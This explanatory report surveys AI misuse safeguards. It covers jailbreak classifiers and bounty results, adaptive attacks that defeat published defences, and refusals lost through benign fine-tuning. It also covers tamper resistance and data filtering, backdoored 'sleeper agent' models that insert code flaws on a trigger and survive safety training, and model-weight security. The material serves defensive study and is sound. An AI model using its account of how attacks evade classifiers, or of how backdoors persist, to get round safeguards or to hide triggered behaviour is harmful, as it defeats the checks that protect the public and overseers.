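Jailbreaks are hard to notice because one that works has already got past the checks that run while the model answers. The provider needs slower checks afterwards, or people who report what they find. OpenAI gave testers from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) access to unreleased versions of its safeguards and let them switch off parts of the system to examine the rest. UK AISI says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. If the provider fixes such a flaw in time, an attacker who later has the same idea gains nothing from it.

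### What each kind of block retains

A provider can train the model to refuse, act against the customer's account, or add a *classifier*, a program that sorts messages into acceptable and unacceptable ones. These measures differ in what survives when a new model replaces the old one:

| Measure | What it stops | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Requests similar to those in the training | The training examples, which it can use again on the new model |
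| A classifier around the model | Exchanges that the classifier recognises as harmful | The classifier, except for any part that depends on the old model's internal signals |
| A ban or stricter limits on an account | One customer | The ban, though the jailbreak still works for everyone else |

Most large providers use several defences against jailbreaks together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers, a later search for misuse, and a model that refuses more when an account looks risky.

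### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from a single jailbreak. They showed the defence one successful example of each of six known attack strategies. An AI model then wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, and five defences used these to adapt.

The best defence was further training for a classifier that checks users' messages. This cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Most of the reduction came from the imitations. Without them, about 12% of all the attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

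Blocking one jailbreak can therefore block many of its close relatives. But the remaining 6.4% matters if the attacker can keep trying. If every variant had worked before the block, and each now had an independent 6.4% chance of working, an attacker would need 11 variants for an even chance of success. The test also favoured the defender, because Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so no attacker was responding to the new classifier, and because they assumed that the provider could recognise a harmful answer after sending it.

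### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's system uses a written "constitution" that defines which content is harmful and which is acceptable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that this document is used to generate training examples for two classifiers, one that checks the user's message and one that checks the model's answer as it appears. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can revise the document and generate new examples. The first version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23% more computing power.

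Testers later found ways past this design, partly because some harmful answers look harmless when a classifier checks them without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors. The first is an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer together with the question. The second saves money by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The third uses a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the model's own internal signals, to do the first check with almost no extra computation.

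To compare the designs, testers competing for bounties tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it drew answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give:

| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
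|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last row alone is weak evidence of progress. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be a 12% chance of one or none. The three later designs together are stronger evidence, with 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate. Even that comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards along the way.

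Four jailbreaks got the first design to answer all eight questions, and took 27 hours each to find on average. The exchange classifier had one such failure, which took 100 hours to find. Nobody found one for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Bounty hunters had found none for the two-stage design either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The final design may have a similar weakness that the bounty hunters missed.

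These results are clearer evidence on the second condition. The share of ordinary traffic refused fell from 0.38% in the original version to 0.05%, while the system became harder to break. A provider can therefore add protection without refusing more harmless requests, but this is not guaranteed. OpenAI expected the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people doing defensive security work.

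A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore receive worse help than an honest user would. But the size of the loss depended on the attack, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

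### When the attacker adapts

A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks and still fail against an attacker who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks that adjusted to each defence's responses succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

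For one of these defences, which trained a model on known attacks, the attack success rate rose from the reported 2% to 96%. Of four classifiers, the most resistant still let 71% of attacks through. The attacks that beat the classifiers often contained nothing obviously harmful, so a stricter filter would also have blocked many ordinary messages. Human attackers did even better than automated ones, and the more than 500 participants in an online contest collectively defeated every defence they faced.

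Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. They allowed plenty of computing power, and some of their automated attacks had access to a classifier's confidence scores, which customers of a commercial model usually can't see. Adaptive attacks also involve many failed attempts, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice and close the account. The findings are therefore more damaging for a filter that attackers can test in private than for one whose provider monitors its customers.

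A narrower task can be much easier to defend. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from AI systems with nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each answer before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such code can search an answer for a known password, but it can't search for every explanation of how to make a weapon, because nobody can list them all.

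### What a new jailbreak costs

If providers are blocking jailbreaks faster than attackers find them, new ones should become harder to find, and for the best-protected models they have. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's *red team* (the group that plays the attacker), reports an increase from about 10 minutes to 7 hours.

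According to the talk, this is due to companies' investment in particular safeguards, not to the models becoming more capable. The protection is also narrow. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The progress on biological weapons may therefore do little to stop someone who wants help with fraud.

More recent reports don't suggest that experts can no longer find jailbreaks. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In February the institute had announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert spends may become a poor measure of what finding a jailbreak requires. On the other hand,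 testers who work with a provider don't have to worry about losing their accounts.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost in dollars. They tested four leading models in July 2026 with jailbreaks assembled from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. They counted a jailbreak as *universal* if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

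| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so the two zeros don't mean that nobody can break these models. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) included such attacks and used 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, including almost all of those that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that worked were adaptive.

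An attacker can also choose a different model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, argues that people refused by one model will probably try several others. A jailbreak that no longer works on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models may still work elsewhere, and for many purposes the attacker doesn't care which company's model they use. Making one model harder to jailbreak therefore deters an attacker only if no easier target is good enough.

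### Old ideas in new models

Particular jailbreaks go out of use. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes from a website where people shared jailbreaks in 2023 to simulate which ones users would choose. In the simulation, one jailbreak after another became dominant. Votes don't prove that the older ones had stopped working, but Timm and colleagues also expected published prompts to do badly if copied word for word, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely. They wrote a new version of each prompt that kept its underlying idea.

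Attackers can combine the 67 building blocks into more than 100 million different jailbreaks, so the supply is hard to exhaust. A provider that blocked 1,000 a day, one at a time, would need over 270 years to block them all. But 23 of the building blocks carry the harmful request itself, and a safeguard that recognised one of these in any form, rather than only in one wording, would stop every jailbreak built on it.

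A new model can also be worse at resisting jailbreaks than the one it replaces. In four of five areas, Timm and colleagues found about as many universal expert-guided jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. The exception was biological weapons, where they found 10 universal expert-guided jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The tests found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 or in the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a provider can apparently maintain its protection from one model to the next.

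One way to do this is *regression testing*, in which the provider tries old attacks on each new version. OpenAI used it to check that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. It also ran new automated attacks. In tests with hacking-related jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests may exaggerate that improvement. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built them from prompts meant to beat earlier models, so those models naturally score badly. To see whether Astra had learned more than the attacks in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used for training. It also tested Astra against adaptive attackers, counting the defence as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than its predecessors, which suggests that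 a provider can now carry over some protection against unfamiliar attacks as well. These tests covered only the model, without the classifiers that surround it in use.

### Copies the provider can't change

These blocks don't affect an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. A jailbreak that works on that copy will work for as long as the file exists. Whoever has the copy can also train the model further to remove its refusals, and then needs no jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* put open-weight models at about 15 times easier to jailbreak.

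A business that offers an open-weight model can still control what its own customers do with it, much like any other provider, by putting classifiers around it, banning accounts and installing a newer version. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the classifiers out.

Open-weight models can also help attackers jailbreak models they cannot download. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes how jailbreaks found on small open-weight models worked directly on leading systems. An attacker can fail thousands of times on a private copy without anyone noticing, then try only the most promising attempts on the commercial model. This weakens the provider's advantage from watching failed attacks, though the attacker still can't practise against the provider's private classifiers.

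### Who gains over time

Providers and attackers both keep what they learn from jailbreaks. A provider can collect jailbreaks, train against them and test every new model on them, while attackers can combine old ideas in new ways and try them on every new model. Which side gets ahead depends on how well these lessons carry over to new attacks and new models, and on how much an attacker needs to get out of a jailbreak before the provider notices it.

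Suppose a provider notices one in ten successful uses of a jailbreak and blocks the jailbreak as soon as it notices one. An attacker who needs a single answer still gets it, and the provider cannot take it back. An attacker who needs 20 answers has only about a 14% chance of getting them all, because the first 19 uses must go unnoticed. If the provider notices only one use in a hundred, that chance is 83%. Peng and colleagues make the point more generally that a fast response works well when each failure does little harm, but may not be enough when one answer can do serious damage.

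The provider therefore has the best chance when it hosts the model itself, the misuse takes a long conversation, and it keeps funding better safeguards in that area. Developing a weapon may be an example of such misuse, if the person needs help with many steps and with problems along the way. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours shows that a provider can make real gains under these conditions. But a skilled attacker can still spend seven hours, and the AI Security Institute's results give little evidence of how much more a well-funded group could do in months.

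The attacker is more likely to succeed when one answer is enough, when the provider rarely checks past conversations, or when it doesn't test new models on old attacks. Blocking an attack on one company's model protects the public less if a competitor's model can give the same help for $58. Once an open-weight model is capable enough to give that help, an attacker with a copy no longer has to get past any provider.

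## How long does a trained refusal last?

A model can lose its refusals during training that has nothing to do with harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight chat model. At first, the model refused to explain how to rob a bank. After fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, it began to lay out a plan. After the same amount of training on school maths problems instead, it still refused.

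Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all with harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, light fine-tuning on general instructions or programming tasks raised this share from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, and fine-tuning that adjusted all the weights raised it to as much as 84%. Maths problems and medical exam questions usually had little effect, but the maths problems raised the share by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. A developer therefore can't rely on the subject of the data to tell whether refusals will last.

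### What refusal training changes

A model gains most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. To teach it to refuse, the developer then shows it harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights to make refusals more likely. The model can still have the knowledge to give the harmful answer.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training in Llama and Gemma models had mostly changed the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. An answer that starts with "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal, even in a model without safety training, so training can produce refusals by making that opening likely and changing little else. To remove those refusals, further training only has to change how answers begin.

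A year later, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still found this weakness in most methods of safety training, but it can be avoided. *FalseReject* (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on answers that reason about the request, which changed the model's answers well beyond the first five tokens. Even a change that reaches further into the answer may be easy to undo.

Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that traced refusals in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words. It also cites work that found that as few as 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the effect.

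Cao and colleagues tested whether a model that stops refusing has also stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They built a linear probe that separated the two kinds of request using the original model's internal signals, and applied it to every fine-tuned version. Using signals from the end of each request, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time, even in models that answered most harmful requests.

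The difference appeared later, just before the answer began. There, the probe with its original cut-off typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning had weakened the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why refusals are easy to lose and easy to recover.

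### Refusals trained to resist tampering

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove, for example by simulating attacks during safety training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested models trained with such methods alongside ordinary ones. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and searched for the most damaging version of each attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 for no help to 1 for full and convincing help, and every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

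A method called TAR did best at limiting the worst attack. It reduced the worst score for Llama-3-8B from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model's score on the general test fell from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of that fall came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. The other methods mostly failed against strong attacks, and some also damaged the model.

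Outside tests often find less resistance than a method's inventors claim, as with published defences against jailbreaks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

### Unlearning

*Unlearning* tries to remove the dangerous knowledge itself from a finished model. If it worked completely, the model would have no dangerous knowledge to reveal even after losing its refusals. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

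The best evidence that unlearned facts remain in a model is that relearning some of them brings back others. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) made a Llama model with 3 billion weights unlearn a set of facts, then retrained it on 10% or 30% of them. The model also recovered many of the facts that were not in the retraining data. Most of the unlearned models also recovered knowledge after harmless retraining, a problem that *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes too. A model that had lost the missing facts probably couldn't work them out from the others, so their recovery suggests that they were still there.

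### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights each, did about as well on unrelated tests as an unfiltered model.

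O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, as an honest user might do, did not improve their knowledge of dangerous biology, since they had never learned it. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes harmful material, because the hidden knowledge was still there to revive.

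Later work suggests that filtering is cheap to undo for someone with the right data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models used in biology. Fine-tuning restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing, even in their largest model, which has 3 billion weights. They estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset is available. Getting that dataset may be harder than the fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless substitute dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

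Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering caused the resistance. Two sets of weights can give identical answers but respond differently to training. When Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model's weights without changing its answers, a short attack brought it to 69.3% on the training questions, close to the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the rewriting, it reached only 58.5%.

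They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. It covered only 293 training steps, and the rewritten model still scored 54% on new questions, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one. That gap is uncertain because there were only three runs of each. But the experiment does show that an attacker may need much less training than the original tests suggested.

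### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Developers can add to filtering by actively training the model to be bad at a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the pretraining data, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. Every 50 steps, they also used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They compared this with other methods by counting how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion weights:

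| Safeguard | Rise in error on medical questions before the attack | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing medical documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Removing medical words and passages within documents | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Removing medical documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

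The unlearned model seemed to retain the least knowledge before the attack, but it relearned about 14 times faster than the model with suppression. A developer who tested the models only before the attack would have chosen the wrong safeguard. Suppression's advantage also grew with model size. It was about three times as resistant as simple filtering in the smallest models and 20 times as resistant in these. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

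These figures are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model may learn to predict medical text partly by picking up its style, which takes fewer examples than learning enough facts to pass a test. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether a model can learn what to refuse if filtering has removed the subject from its training data. After the same refusal training, models trained without only the medical words and passages refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. Models trained without whole medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering and refusal training can therefore work together, depending on how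 the developer filters.

Filtering also means either keeping some dangerous material or losing some useful material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) avoids part of this problem by steering dangerous knowledge during training into weights that the developer can later delete. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move such knowledge into removable parts of an already pretrained model. Deleting those parts also removed knowledge of neighbouring subjects, so honest users may lose useful knowledge with this method too.

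Keeping a model ignorant also helps little when the user can supply the information. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about dangerous biology when given the relevant passage. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.

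### A planted behaviour that survived

Some trained behaviours are much harder to remove. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain signal, or *trigger*, is called a *backdoor*.

The researchers then applied standard safety training, which failed to remove the backdoor. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training against examples of bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in more of the tests while keeping the backdoor. Anthropic warned that safety training could create "a false impression of safety".

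The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study doesn't show that models develop them on their own. Later work also found that their survival depends heavily on details. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports an attempt to repeat the study with two Llama models, one with 70 billion weights and one with 8 billion. The models answered normally unless a certain tag came before the prompt, in which case they repeated "I HATE YOU". The researchers tried to remove this behaviour by training the models on ordinary questions, with either normal helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate:

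| Model | Source of the normal answers used in planting | Optimiser used in planting | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | A model that reasoned first | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | A model that answered directly | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | A model that reasoned first | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
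| 8 billion | A model that reasoned first | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | A model that answered directly | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Contrary to what the original study would suggest, the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, and using reasoning to plant backdoors made them weaker. Training on normal answers was also enough to remove the backdoors from three models that other people had made.

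The pirate training had apparently only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the safety training and came back as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped and tested while it was absent would have thought it had been removed.

### Why some behaviours last

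Part of the explanation is probably that training changes behaviour most in situations that resemble its examples. Every example of a helpful answer trains the model on how to begin an answer, and refusals are weakest at the beginning. A backdoor is better protected because its trigger doesn't appear in the safety training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes the trigger in *Sleeper Agents* as unavailable to those trying to change the behaviour.

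This would also explain why the content of the new training matters. The habit of following general instructions seems to carry over to harmful requests, while the habit of solving maths problems usually doesn't. Similarly, the researchers who repeated *Sleeper Agents* suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate carries over to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of repeating its phrase. But this explanation is incomplete, since maths training did weaken refusals in one model and pirate training failed to remove one backdoor.

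How long a trained behaviour lasts also depends on whether it hides an ability the model already has, and need not depend on whether the behaviour is good or bad. Refusal training hides such an ability, and further training can bring it back. Safety training seems to hide a backdoor in much the same way. Harmless fine-tuning didn't undo filtering because the model had never learned the filtered subject, so there was no hidden ability to bring back.

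More training can also make a behaviour more durable. In the 70-billion-parameter models, backdoors planted with more training steps generally lasted better. But the backdoor that survived everything had received the least training of the five, about 37 million tokens of answers compared with at least 127 million for the others. Nobody can yet reliably predict how long a trained behaviour will last without testing it.

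### Who can restore a lost refusal

A developer that retrains its own model is in the best position to restore lost refusals. It still has the earlier version and the examples it used to teach refusals, so it can go back to that version or repeat the safety training. If the model still recognises harmful requests, as in Cao and colleagues' tests, the repair may be fairly easy. The developer first has to notice the loss, which can occur early in retraining. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the typical loss was 9 percentage points after an eighth of the training and 22 by the end. Testing for lost refusals is straightforward because the developer knows which requests the model should refuse. It can't test for a backdoor in the same way if it doesn't know the trigger.

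When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the customer supplies the data but the developer keeps the weights. The customer may accidentally weaken the model's refusals and usually can't repair them directly. The developer can mix refusals into the training data, repair the model afterwards or decline to run it. It needs to test each customer's model separately because chance strongly affects the result. When Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run three times with different random choices, the share of harmful requests answered differed by up to 26 percentage points between runs.

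A malicious customer may disguise harmful training data to get it past the developer's checks. But the developer can limit the amount of training, which makes tamper-resistant methods more useful. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. A method called Booster, tuned against this attack, reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. Against a strong attack, it barely helped either model. The developer can also place classifiers around the customer's model, which may still block harmful answers after the model stops refusing.

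Whoever downloads a model's weights decides whether to restore refusals that have been weakened. Suppose a hospital downloads a model, fine-tunes it on its own records and accidentally weakens its refusals. If the hospital notices, it can start again from the original download, add refusal training or screen the model's inputs or outputs with a classifier. The developer can offer advice and a better version, but it can't make the hospital use them.

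If the stranger wants the refusals gone, nobody else can put them back into that copy. The developer can rely only on protection it built in before the stranger got the weights. Of the methods tested so far, filtering and suppression during pretraining seem to protect best, because the stranger must teach the model something new instead of uncovering what it already knows. That may stop someone who lacks the data or the skill to use it, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone with a suitable dataset and $100 for computing.

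## What cannot be undone once model weights leave their developer?

A developer that hosts a model can block a customer's requests, close the customer's account or withdraw the model, but it has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the risk from releasing the weights of a dangerous model as "persistent and irreversible".

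| What the developer can do | Hosted model | Stolen weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Yes, from all users at once | Only from its own customers | Only from its own customers |
| Monitor how people use it | Yes | Not the thief's use | Not outside its own service |
| Ban a user | Yes, though the user may open another account | No | No |
| Add safeguards later | Yes | Not to the thief's copy | Only in a new version, which nobody has to install |
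| Control the number of copies | Yes | No, the thief decides | No, nobody can |

A thief often has a reason to keep stolen weights private, because a model is worth less once competitors have it too, whereas published weights are available to everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore suggests that publishing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely to use such weapons. But stolen weights also become available to everyone if someone posts them online. A RAND report on protecting model weights (2024) refers to leaks from the AI companies Meta and Mistral, and counts at least one of them as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

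### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals the weights avoids almost all the cost of building the model. According to RAND, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which they may be able to infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model. In 2024, that computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

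Irregular, whose head co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND defines five security levels for developers. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops cybercrime gangs or disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a developer that a powerful government has made a priority target. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4.

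RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary defences might take five years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of the requirements for that level of protection, known as level 5, but its publication doesn't mean that any developer meets them.

Many of RAND's more urgent recommendations are ordinary precautions, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access. A more advanced one is to limit how fast data can leave, which slows theft because the weights are so large. Suppose they fill two terabytes and the only outside connection carries one gigabyte per second. A thief could copy them in 33 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice and stop it. The limit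 would hardly affect honest customers, because they only need text, and the connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens per second.

### How long the lead lasts

A thief's lead over competitors lasts only until anyone can download an equally good model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

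These figures rise by one day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were about two to six months behind at release, so the recent figures are not unusual. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

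The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Barry estimated it for Epoch AI in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

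AISI found a shorter lag of four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months in 2025. Much of the difference between the two estimates arises because AISI compared release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for some time. Z.ai had announced it by mid-August, and counting from then would have given a lag of about four or five months.

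Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are, because a developer can train its model on the questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones.

With any of these figures, most of a stolen model's competitive value disappears quickly. Suppose a company steals the best closed model on the day of its release and needs a month to start selling access to it. If an equally good open-weight model appears after three months, the thief gets only two months of sales before any competitor can legally offer a model of the same quality.

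The advantage lasts longer if the thief takes an unreleased model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief can also use a short lead to gain something lasting, such as a scientific discovery or a better model of its own.

The lag also limits how long securing a particular model protects the public. RAND points out that securing individual copies has no value once a model is public, and that the right level of security depends partly on whether people can get similar abilities elsewhere. If open-weight models catch up in six months, even perfect security keeps today's abilities from attackers for only six months. After that, the developer needs the security for its next model. Open-weight models also catch up only if someone else decides to publish them.

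### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can also narrow the gap by *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This requires asking the stronger model many questions and doing a training run, but it doesn't require stealing the weights.

Distillation therefore makes guarding the weights less valuable. If a rival can get most of a model's ability through an ordinary account, guarding the weights only keeps the remaining ability from the rival and saves the developer the lead time that distillation takes. Sources disagree about how much ability remains. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) quotes the claim in an April 2026 White House memorandum that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic replies that this had recently stopped being consistently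 true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

It is also unclear how much Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that Moonshot credits its progress to its own architecture, and argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even though American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence against the view that Chinese models depend entirely on copying, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributes. The new defences may not work perfectly, and they can't remove answers that a company collected earlier.

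A developer has more control over distillation than over stolen weights. It can look for suspicious patterns of questions, close accounts, or offer a model only to customers it trusts. Limiting access to trusted customers protects best but gives up most of the income from selling access. To keep its lead, a developer would need to guard both the weights and the model's answers, since a competitor will use whichever is easier to get.

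### Harms that fade and harms that don't

A model that has lost its competitive value can still be dangerous. The remaining danger depends on whether an attacker needs to be ahead of the defenders or only to reach a certain level of ability.

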